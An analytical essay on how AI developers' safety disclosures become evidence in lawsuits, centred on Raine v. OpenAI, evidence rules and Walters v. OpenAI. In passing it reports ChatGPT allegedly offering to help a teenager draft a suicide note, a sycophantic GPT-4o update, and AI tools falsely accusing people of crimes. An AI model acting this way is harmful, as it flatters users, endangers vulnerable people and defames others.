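# AI safety disclosures as evidence against the companies that publish them

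## What AI developers publish about safety, and for whom

AI developers publish a lot about the safety of their own systems, including tests that the systems failed. They write mostly for users, researchers and regulators, but anyone can read what they publish. In its *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, OpenAI described a new test built from conversations with "multiple rounds of prompt input and model response within the same conversation". Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers later quoted the phrase in their *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI to argue that the company had tested an earlier model, GPT-4o, too lightly. Bereaved families are one of several groups that now use these documents against the companies that wrote them, and people disagree about whether the practice does any good.

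### Model cards and their intended readers

The oldest form of safety disclosure is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model on release. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the systems were in use. Buyers had learned very little from the documentation, where there was any. A card would therefore set out the model's intended and unsuitable uses, how its makers had tested it, and how its performance differed between groups, for instance by age or race. The paper gave two small examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments.

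Mitchell and colleagues also listed the people they expected to read the cards. Most entries are people who build or choose software, but policymakers are also included. The last entry is "impacted individuals", who may use a card to understand how a model works or "to pursue remedies". So the nine designers, eight of whom gave Google addresses, expected some readers to have grievances. They did not define "remedies", which could include a letter to the company as well as a lawsuit, but a family that quotes a test score in court is doing something close to what they described. Copyright holders who search a description of training data for their own books probably qualify too. A campaigner who quotes a developer's warnings to try to have the developer stopped fits the list less clearly.

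Model cards became common, but many contain little specific information about safety. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public library of models whose files anyone can download. They found cards for 498 of them. Only 376 models had fields specifically about safety, and those fields often held a general disclaimer, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing any test or failure. Such cards contain little that a hostile reader could quote or a software developer could use.

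### System cards, frameworks and the rest

Developers of the largest models write at much greater length. A system card covers a model together with the safeguards around it, such as monitoring and usage policies. The developer's own staff write it and publish it when the model comes out. In the abstract of the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI conceded that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company hoped to encourage "further exploration" of several subjects, among them "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance", meaning that people may treat the software as a person and lean on it too much. That passage is meant for researchers, as is much of the unflattering detail in later cards. In the system card for *GPT-5.3 Instant* (March 2026), for example, OpenAI reported that the new model did worse than its predecessor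 on tests about self-harm.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of standing rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decided to treat one of the GPT-5 models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Developers write frameworks for regulators, outside experts and the staff who have to follow them. A risk report applies such rules to a particular model, or to the developer's internal use of its models, and gives the developer's estimate of the remaining danger. Its main readers are officials and specialists.

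Incident disclosures are usually blog posts, and their first readers are customers who have noticed something wrong. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and explained that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The Raine family's lawyers quote that sentence, and so does Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which introduces it with the words "OpenAI later admitted".

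Two further kinds of document describe how a developer makes a model. A behaviour specification sets out how the model ought to respond to users. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company writes it "so that you can see" what behaviour it intends. OpenAI revises the document in public, so readers can compare versions. The Raine lawyers did, and they argue that OpenAI replaced a flat rule of refusal on self-harm with softer instructions. A training-data summary describes what a model learned from. In a system card it may take up only a few lines. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed information from the public internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, which is too general for an author to tell whether a particular book was included.

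### Voluntary statements and legal duties

Until 2025, developers published nearly all of this by choice. In the findings of SB 53, a September 2025 law, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "voluntarily" made safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently (text reproduced in AGORA, 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*).

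SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Reports of serious incidents go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests.

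SB 53 uses "catastrophic" for risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes control. This excludes a chatbot's replies to one suicidal teenager, so even if SB 53 had been in force at the time, it would not have required OpenAI to publish the self-harm scores that the Raine family's lawyers quote. The law also lets developers make required disclosures in an ordinary system card, which can therefore mix compulsory and voluntary statements that readers cannot easily tell apart.

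New York's RAISE Act, in the final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of this but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits, unlike the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

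California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level summary of where their training data came from and roughly how much there was, and to state whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law as compelled speech. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would ultimately win (Sokhansanj and Arnold 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*). In June 2026 the law was in effect and xAI's appeal was pending.

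In the European Union, AI developers need not publish most of their documentation. The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and a provider can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories keep documentation on each model for at least ten years and give it on request to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build on the model. The Code recommends publishing this documentation but does not require it, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For the most advanced models, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also commits signatories to publish summaries of their safety framework and of the report on each model,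 where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act obliges every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027. The EU did not change Article 53, and IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* gives 2 August 2026 as the enforcement date.

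### Adversarial use and misquotation

Adversarial use means using a disclosure against its author's interests, whether in court, before a regulator or in a campaign. The term does not imply that the use is fair or unfair, since a hostile reader can quote a company accurately. Misquotation, a separate fault, means changing the words or leaving out context needed to understand them. Friendly readers do it too.

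In the Raine complaint, the lawyers write that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on the self-harm instructions category of OpenAI's standard test, which used single prompts, and 73.5 percent on a new test with longer conversations. They conclude that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores". They quote OpenAI's system card accurately, but leave out its statement that OpenAI had designed the new test to be harder and expected lower scores. Some of the drop may come from harder questions and some from longer conversations, and the two scores don't show how much each contributed. The lawyers also call the figure a success rate for "identifying" self-harm requests, but the test measured how often the model avoided an unsafe answer. OpenAI's comparison scores came from the latest versions of its live models, so the GPT-4o it tested may differ from the one Adam Raine used.

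These omissions weaken the inference, but a lawyer could restore every caveat and still have an argument. OpenAI itself contrasted the old test with the new, "highly multiturn" one, and wrote that recent models scored so close to perfectly on the old test that it no longer gave "a useful signal of incremental changes".

Some safety figures are misleading when quoted without their caveats. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, reports that the August version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 on a new mental-health test and the October version scored 0.926. The addendum states above the table that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Citing the August score as evidence that ChatGPT had mishandled nearly three-quarters of all conversations about mental health would therefore misrepresent the result.

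### Some legal vocabulary

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, a document in which the person suing (the plaintiff) sets out unproven allegations against the other side (the defendant). Lawyers write it to persuade, usually before they have seen any of the defendant's internal records, which is why the Raine complaint has phrases like "the GPT-5 System Card suggests".

Later, in discovery, each side can demand the other's internal documents, so the plaintiff's lawyers can ask for the test results and emails behind a published statement. A detailed system card helps them know what to ask for.

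In law, an admission is a party's own statement that the opposing party may offer as evidence against it. A statement can be an admission even if it is not a confession and the speaker did not think it was damaging. OpenAI's remark about "overly supportive" responses can therefore serve as an admission, even though it was an explanation to customers.

Notice is proof that a company knew of a danger, or should have known, so the date of a disclosure matters. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI posted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, something it had "learned over time". Adam Raine had died four months earlier, so the post alone can't establish what OpenAI knew in April, and the lawyers have to rely on the words "over time" to argue that it knew by then. The 2024 card that invited research into emotional overreliance is more useful on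 timing because it predates his death, but naming a subject for study is not the same as knowing that a product is dangerous.

### Two rival answers

Does adversarial use make developers more accountable, or does it teach them to test and publish less?

People who give the first answer see hostile readers as part of how disclosure is supposed to work. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as relying on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation. The state makes developers publish and leaves the public and "other actors" to judge which models are good. A plaintiff's lawyer who compares a company's framework with its conduct is one of those actors. A developer that expects the comparison has a reason to keep its promises and fix the problems its tests find.

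The other answer starts from the fact that much of the record is voluntary. OpenAI did not have to build a harder self-harm test or publish an older model's score on it. If every such number ends up in a complaint, the company's lawyers will prefer a vaguer card. Its managers may prefer not to run the test at all, since discovery can reach unpublished results. A fall in candid writing, testing or publishing for this reason is a chilling effect, and the American safety laws would do little to prevent one outside the catastrophic risks they cover. Both answers assume that developers pay attention to hostile readers, but they differ over whether a developer responds by changing the product or by changing what it measures and writes down.

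## How a published statement becomes evidence in court

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a system card in March that includes the sentence "In long conversations the model sometimes stops giving crisis advice." In June, a user dies by suicide after weeks of long conversations with the model, and the family sues. How the family's lawyers can use the sentence depends on the kind of claim they bring, because each kind requires them to prove different things. The details vary between American states, but the common version follows.

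### One sentence, five claims

In a negligence claim, the family must prove that the developer owed the user a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done, and that this caused the death. Companies are generally liable only for harms they could have foreseen, so the natural defence is that nobody could have predicted this one. The March sentence defeats most of that defence because it shows that the developer knew of the danger three months before the death. The family will still need other evidence of what a careful developer would have done with the same knowledge, and will need the chat logs to prove that the model stopped giving advice to this user.

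A design-defect claim is about the product more than the company's conduct. In many states the family must show that a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost and would have reduced the danger. The word "sometimes" helps the family here. If the model gives crisis advice in short conversations but drops it in long ones, it is already capable of the safer behaviour. The family's expert can then propose ways to maintain that behaviour, such as a separate program that watches for signs of suicide risk and displays a helpline number however long the chat has run. The expert still has to show that this would have worked. The family may also have to persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product, which courts have not settled.

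The sentence can help either side in a claim for failure to warn. The family must prove that the developer knew or should have known of a danger that users would not notice for themselves, that it gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would probably have prevented the harm. The sentence proves that the developer knew of the danger, but the developer will reply that it was also the warning. That reply is weak if the sentence appeared only in a long technical document that no ordinary user opens. To show that a warning would have prevented the harm, the family may do better to argue that a parent would have acted on it, since the user might have ignored any warning while in crisis.

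Consumer-protection laws forbid misleading statements to customers about things that matter to them. The March sentence is true, so it can't be the deception, but it can help show that the developer's other statements were misleading. If an advertisement promised support "whenever you need it", the card shows that the company had information to the contrary when it ran the advertisement. Some of these laws also require proof that the customer relied on the promise and lost money. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud similarly compare a company's public statements with the facts it knew.

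Finally, the family may ask for punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must trace this to a senior person. The published sentence shows that somebody at the developer knew about the fault, but the family needs internal emails to show that an executive considered a fix and decided against it. The sentence even helps the defence a little, because a company that publishes a fault looks less like one that is hiding it.

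### Before anyone has seen the files

A federal judge will dismiss a complaint unless the facts alleged in it make the claim plausible. The judge assumes that those facts are true but disregards bare conclusions, so alleging only that "the developer knew its chatbot was dangerous" does little to help the family. Yet the family normally has to survive this stage before it can use discovery to find out what the developer knew. A system card is one of the few ways around this problem. By quoting the March sentence in the complaint, the family can support its allegation of knowledge with a dated statement from the developer. However, a plaintiff who relies on a document generally allows the judge to read the rest of it, so if the next paragraph of the card describes a fix, the defendant can point to it immediately.

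State courts can be more lenient. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) asked only whether success was "reasonably conceivable", a lower standard than the federal one. The activist Robert Starbuck had sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, which falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He alleged that the tools had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users, a number that came from the AI itself. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the AI's output unreliable and also rely on its number. Adams accepted the number as possible at this stage and let the case go ahead.

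The value of a published statement as evidence also depends on what other evidence the plaintiff can get. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied disputes over access to evidence about AI and older automated systems. They describe a "Catch-22" in which the plaintiff can't justify a request for internal material without knowing what is in it, and the company doesn't have to hand anything over until the plaintiff justifies the request. They call the result the privatization of proof. The company usually controls the model, the data, the design documents and the logs of user activity. It also has more expertise, computing power and testing tools, so a plaintiff who does win access may not be able to do much with it.

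Past lawsuits give some idea of what evidence plaintiffs have trouble getting. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over software that screens job applicants, the court accepted Workday's statement that it had no data from evaluating its model for bias. The company withheld its internal audits as confidential legal material. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors suing over training data obtained an employee's records of downloads from a library of pirated books only after company witnesses had denied that such records existed. Disabled people in Idaho won almost complete access to the tool used to cut their care budgets, and asked for the state's tests of its accuracy and bias. The state had never tested the tool, and lawyers had advised the state to halt any testing or improvement during the lawsuit.

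The developer may also have replaced the June version by the time of the trial. The family may then be unable to test the model the user was talking to, and the published result may be the best surviving measurement of it.

Publishing can also work against the plaintiff. In *Chubbs*, a 2015 California case, a defendant asked to inspect the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. The court refused, partly because patents and published articles already described the method. But a description of a method can't reveal a mistake in the code that carries it out. When experts inspected a similar DNA program, they found that it silently dropped some of the data, and its documentation didn't mention this. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which someone contested access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined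 to order disclosure in 21 of them. Most such disputes are criminal cases about a single product, and the researchers chose their other cases from news reports, a casebook and their own knowledge, so these figures don't give a refusal rate for AI lawsuits in general. Still, a chatbot developer could borrow the argument from *Chubbs* and say that its system card already contains all the information the plaintiff needs.

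Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges who have to settle these disputes. Suppose the family asks for the full results behind the March sentence. The judge first asks whether the family could prove its claim without them, and whether it could prove the claim even with everything the developer has. If the answer to either is such that more access would be pointless, the request fails. Otherwise the judge compares two ratios, and the request passes if

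benefit of the requested access ÷ risk to the developer ≥ benefit of the minimum access ÷ risk to the developer.

The minimum is whatever the family would need to reproduce the basis of its claim, perhaps permission to run long test conversations on the June version. The developer can then offer a substitute if it is equally useful and doesn't worsen the ratio. The calculation is less exact than it looks, because nobody can reliably price the risk of a trade secret leaking. But the baseline is a good idea, because it would give someone with a recognised legal claim a starting point that did not depend on what the company had chosen to publish.

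### Getting the sentence admitted

At trial, the family faces the rule against hearsay, which usually excludes statements made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what they assert is true. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, however, a party's statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it. This includes statements the party made or adopted, statements by people it authorised to speak on the subject, and statements its employees made about matters within their job while they still held it.

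A system card qualifies easily. A post about the test by one of the developer's safety engineers would also qualify, unless the engineer had already resigned. In that case, the family would probably need the engineer to testify. If the card repeats an outside evaluator's finding with approval, the developer may have adopted that finding as its own.

The developer can't use the rule to offer its own card as proof that its safeguards worked. If an opponent quotes a sentence from the card, however, Rule 106 lets the developer insist on adding any other part that in fairness belongs with it. In the Raine case, OpenAI could therefore ask to add the missing caveats about its harder test. The developer may also explain or contradict the quoted sentence, because an admission isn't conclusive. The judge may exclude the sentence if it concerns a different model or would mislead the jury far more than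 it would help.

If the company had instead published the card in September, three months after the death, with a second sentence saying "We have since introduced an on-screen reminder of helpline numbers," lawyers would call the reminder a subsequent remedial measure. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would bar the family from using it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair isn't an admission of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents, and, more importantly, that the law should not discourage anyone from making a product safer.

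The family may still use the reminder for other purposes. If the developer disputes that a reminder was feasible, the family can answer that the developer has since built one. The committee cites a case in which a court admitted Boeing's redesign of an aircraft part for this reason. A developer can prevent this use by conceding that the reminder was feasible. The family may also use a later change to prove that the developer controlled the feature, if it denies this, or to impeach a witness (attack the witness's credibility). For example, if an executive testifies that the model was already as safe as anyone could make it, the family could ask about the reminder.

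The September card's first sentence describes the fault, and Rule 407 may not exclude it. The rule covers "measures" without defining them, and judges read the word differently. Many federal courts admit tests and investigations made after an accident, because finding a fault doesn't by itself prevent an injury. On that reading, the family may quote the sentence about the fault but not the one about the reminder.

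The rule also protects only measures taken after the injury in question. A comment from the Minnesota Legislature on the state's version cites a case in which the rule did not exclude evidence of design changes made after a customer bought the product but before the accident. This matters a lot for chatbots because a developer changes its service for everyone at once, while its users come to harm at different times. The September reminder counts as a later measure in the lawsuit over the June death, but if another user dies in November, that user's family can offer the reminder as proof that the developer already knew about the problem.

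State courts have their own rules. California bars evidence of later repairs as proof of negligence or culpable conduct, but its supreme court held in 1974 that the bar does not apply to strict-liability claims over defective products. This is a large gap because many AI companies have their headquarters in California. Under Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. An email to subscribers about the fault might count as such a notice, but a public system card is less likely to. None of these rules on repairs would keep out the original March card, because the developer published it before anyone was hurt.

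### Walters v. OpenAI

So far the published statement has mostly helped the plaintiff, but a warning can also defeat a claim. Developers' best example is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Georgia judge Tracie Cason decided on 19 May 2025.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. Riehl then gave it a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after further attempts it produced a summary that falsely described the lawsuit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl realised within an hour and a half that the accusation was made up, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

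Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out the three separate grounds on which Cason gave OpenAI summary judgment, a win without a trial. OpenAI's warnings counted heavily in the first. Defamation requires a statement that a reasonable reader could take as fact, and Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken this one that way. OpenAI's terms of use warned of errors, and ChatGPT had displayed messages to Riehl saying that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began. Riehl also had reason to doubt the statement after seeing ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, and had a copy of the real complaint to check it against.

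The second ground was fault. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Cason found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care through "industry-leading efforts" to reduce errors and "robust and recurrent warnings to users". Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert. As a public figure, he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) explains that the company's warnings didn't prove this, because knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes is different from knowing that a specific answer is false.

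The third ground, unrelated to warnings, was that Walters had conceded under oath that the false summary did him no harm. OpenAI would therefore have won without any disclaimer, so it is risky to read the decision as a general rule that disclaimers work. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons, though he noted that if such disclaimers are enough, this whole type of lawsuit is moot. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will remain enough as people come to trust AI more.

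One passage, though, is relevant well beyond defamation. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. Cason answered, in a passage Goldman quotes, that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". If other courts follow this in injury cases, the March sentence will not prove negligence on its own, and the family will also have to show what the developer should have done about the fault.

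### When a warning protects and when it proves knowledge

Even in *Walters*, the warnings helped OpenAI only later in the case. Cason refused to dismiss it in January 2024, and OpenAI won 16 months later, after discovery had shown what Riehl saw and believed. In the Starbuck case, Google tried to use its disclaimers at an earlier stage, but Adams would not consider them then because nothing before the court showed which users had seen which warning. Adams did, however, consider Starbuck's complaints. Google's lawyers received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements, which dates from 14 August. Adams held that the letters could support a finding that Google knew about the problem and let it continue.

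On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for a false AI summary that linked a publishing house to subscription scams, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*. Google had not corrected the summary after a formal demand, and its advice to users to check the answers did not protect it from liability, according to Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers*. The ruling is an interim injunction under German law, and Google said it would appeal.

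The main question seems to be whether the warning reached someone who could act on it. Riehl could, because ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the link and he had the real document to compare. The fault described in the March sentence is much harder for a user to guard against, because a person in crisis who gets no helpline number from the model has no sign that anything is missing. But a company that reads the card and then builds a counselling app on the model knows of the fault and can test for it. If that company sues, the same sentence may be a good defence for the developer.

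How much a statement proves also depends on its wording. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" proves very little about any particular danger, and *Walters* suggests that courts won't treat it as a confession. The March sentence is specific enough to prove that the developer knew of this danger, but it sits in a document that the user never saw. That combination hurts the developer, and more so with each month the fault goes unfixed. A warning also doesn't usually excuse a dangerous design that the developer could have made safer at a reasonable cost. A developer that showed the same warning on screen during long chats, with a helpline number beside it, would have a much better defence and would also have fixed part of the problem.

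## Lawsuits over deaths and deceptive safety claims

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, and their lawyers filed a longer version of the complaint that October. Both versions make the same seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. The October version relies far more on OpenAI's own documents.

The original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) has 83 paragraphs of factual background, 44 of which recount what Adam and ChatGPT wrote to each other. Only the last three deal with the GPT-5 System Card, which OpenAI had published 19 days before the filing. The lawyers write that the card makes the testing of GPT-4o look "even more egregious than previously understood", so they evidently thought they had a case before they read it. The amended complaint keeps those three paragraphs and adds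 a 24-paragraph section on the instructions OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT, as well as passages on a new blog post and on what OpenAI did after the family sued.

These are the main OpenAI publications in the two versions:

| OpenAI's publication | Version | What the lawyers use it to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Founding charter | Both | OpenAI dropped its promise to put humanity first |
| Preparedness Framework | Both | OpenAI rushed testing that its own rules required |
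| Descriptions of ChatGPT's memory feature | Both | OpenAI collected personal details to make users dependent |
| Documentation of its moderation tool | Both | OpenAI could detect messages about self-harm |
| Post on the flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Both | OpenAI built GPT-4o to please users |
| GPT-5 System Card, August 2025 | Both | OpenAI tested GPT-4o on single prompts |
| Model Spec, the line "assume best intentions" | Both | OpenAI gave ChatGPT contradictory orders |
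| Behaviour guidelines of 2022 | Amended | ChatGPT once had to refuse |
| Model Spec, May 2024 and February 2025 | Amended | OpenAI removed that safeguard on purpose |
| Post on crisis safeguards, 26 August 2025 | Amended | OpenAI knew that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| Announcements of parental controls and an expert council, autumn 2025 | Amended | OpenAI's reforms were for show |

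Only the GPT-5 card and the two blog posts contain much that is unflattering to OpenAI. The charter is a promise and the memory page is close to advertising, but the lawyers also make good use of OpenAI's favorable claims about itself. OpenAI's documentation lists its moderation tool as up to 99.8 percent accurate for self-harm. According to the complaint, the tool flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and nothing stopped the conversations, while the photograph he sent hours before his death received a self-harm score of zero. The accuracy claim helps the family whether or not it is true, because OpenAI either ignored reliable warnings or overstated the tool's accuracy.

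At a June 2025 hearing in a separate copyright case, OpenAI explained how it trains ChatGPT to refuse some requests. The Raine lawyers quote this explanation to argue that OpenAI could also have made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide methods.

### A new test and an old model

The paragraphs on the GPT-5 card depend on two scores for GPT-4o, one from OpenAI's older test of requests for self-harm instructions and one from its newer, harder test. A score on either test is the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI has since published scores on the newer test for later models, which help in judging the comparison.

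| Model and test | Published in | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, older test | GPT-5 card, as the complaint reports it | 100 |
| GPT-4o, newer test | GPT-5 card, as the complaint reports it | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 default model, August version, newer test | October 2025 addendum | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 default model, August version, newer test | GPT-5.1 card | 85.8 |
| GPT-5 default model, October version, newer test | October 2025 addendum | 89.0 |
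| GPT-5 default model, October version, newer test | GPT-5.1 card | 94.3 |

The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" and that the model failed once conversations grew longer. But the newer test also has harder questions, and the complaint gives scores only for easy questions asked alone and hard questions at the end of a long conversation. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to publish the other two scores, for easy questions at the end of a long conversation and hard questions asked alone. If GPT-4o would also have scored about 74 on hard questions asked alone, the length of the conversation made no difference.

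OpenAI also chose difficult questions, so the 26.5 percent of answers that GPT-4o got wrong isn't an estimate of how often it failed teenagers. In the October addendum, OpenAI describes the whole set of tests as deliberately challenging and says it built the newest ones around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". A model that mishandles one conversation in a thousand might fail a quarter of a test built from conversations like the ones it got wrong, even though its record with ordinary users hasn't changed.

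The lawyers are partly right to call the newer test "more realistic". In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI describes the test's conversations as representative of challenging examples from real use.

The later scores also make GPT-4o look less unusual. OpenAI already had the newer test when it released GPT-5's default model, which still broke the rules in about a fifth of its answers, according to the addendum. The GPT-5.1 card gives the same August version a score five points higher, a difference nearly as large as the seven-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the table. OpenAI may have changed the questions between the two documents, and it warns in the GPT-5.4 card that its tests vary somewhat from run to run. A careful expert witness would therefore put little weight on a seven-point gap. The similar scores don't excuse OpenAI, since two models in a row can share a defect.

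The card is good evidence that a model could get a perfect score on the older test and still give dangerous answers to realistic requests. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI did before it released GPT-4o in May 2024, because the scores come from a later version of the model and cover only the tests that OpenAI scored. Developers also pay people to attack a model in free conversation, which is known as red teaming, and the card's score for GPT-4o doesn't show how much of that OpenAI did. The family's lawyers write that the card "suggests" single-prompt testing, which seems about right. They go too far when they say that OpenAI "actively concealed" the danger, at least if the proof is a number that OpenAI published. OpenAI might have known earlier and kept quiet, but only internal records could show that.

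The comparison is a fair reason to demand OpenAI's test records from 2024, and a poor substitute for them.

OpenAI ran the newer test on GPT-4o because readers needed an older model's score to interpret GPT-5's. The results of this better test became evidence about a product OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. OpenAI doesn't seem to have reduced its testing in response. Before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it added tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

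### From refusing to listening

The amended complaint focuses more on OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT than on any test, and compares three versions of them. Under guidelines from July 2022, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for self-harm content with an answer such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first Model Spec. ChatGPT was now to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations". ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm", but it still had to stay in the conversation.

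The lawyers say that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking, and that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. The three documents are better evidence than the GPT-5 card. OpenAI wrote them all before Adam died, so there is no doubt that it knew its own rules. The family can point to the old rule as a safer design. Changing a rule is also a deliberate act, which matters for punitive damages.

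The lawyers overstate the old rule. They describe it as a ban on "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", but the guidelines prohibit content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. A teenager who writes that he feels suicidal isn't obviously asking for such content. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a 2026 complaint about another death, her mother's lawyers recount that Alice Carrier asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts in March 2024, when the 2022 guidelines were still in force. ChatGPT suggested a helpline, therapy and a safety plan, a reply the lawyers call appropriate. This is a reason to doubt that the guidelines banned all discussion of suicide, although ChatGPT may have had such a rule and not followed it.

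The Raine lawyers also contradict themselves in the amended complaint. In one paragraph, kept from the original complaint, they say the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. In a later one, they say OpenAI eliminated the duty to refuse. They may mean that ChatGPT still had to refuse to give instructions but could no longer refuse to talk. That distinction would be sensible, but it would make the change smaller than they suggest.

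It is also unclear whether refusing is safer, because a person in crisis who gets "I can't answer that" may not turn to anyone else. In an open letter of September 2025, the clinicians whom the lawyers cite called for an approach that is firmer than the Model Spec but kinder than the old guidelines. They wanted ChatGPT to reply at once that it was not human and could not give the support needed, and to send the user to a trusted person or the 988 crisis line.

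The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but a model may behave differently. The February 2025 version forbade ChatGPT to encourage self-harm, yet according to the complaint, ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a suicide note. The family can argue that OpenAI's rules were bad or that ChatGPT broke them. A jury might find the second argument easier to accept. The evidence for it comes from Adam's conversations, and the Model Spec only provides the standard that ChatGPT allegedly failed to meet.

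### Two posts and their dates

Many complaints quote OpenAI's description of responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", which comes from a post of 29 April 2025 about an update to GPT-4o. According to the Carrier lawyers, OpenAI released that update a few days after 17 April and withdrew it about a week later. Adam Raine died on 11 April, and Michael Lines, the plaintiff in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, attempted suicide on 28 March, so neither could have been using the update at the time.

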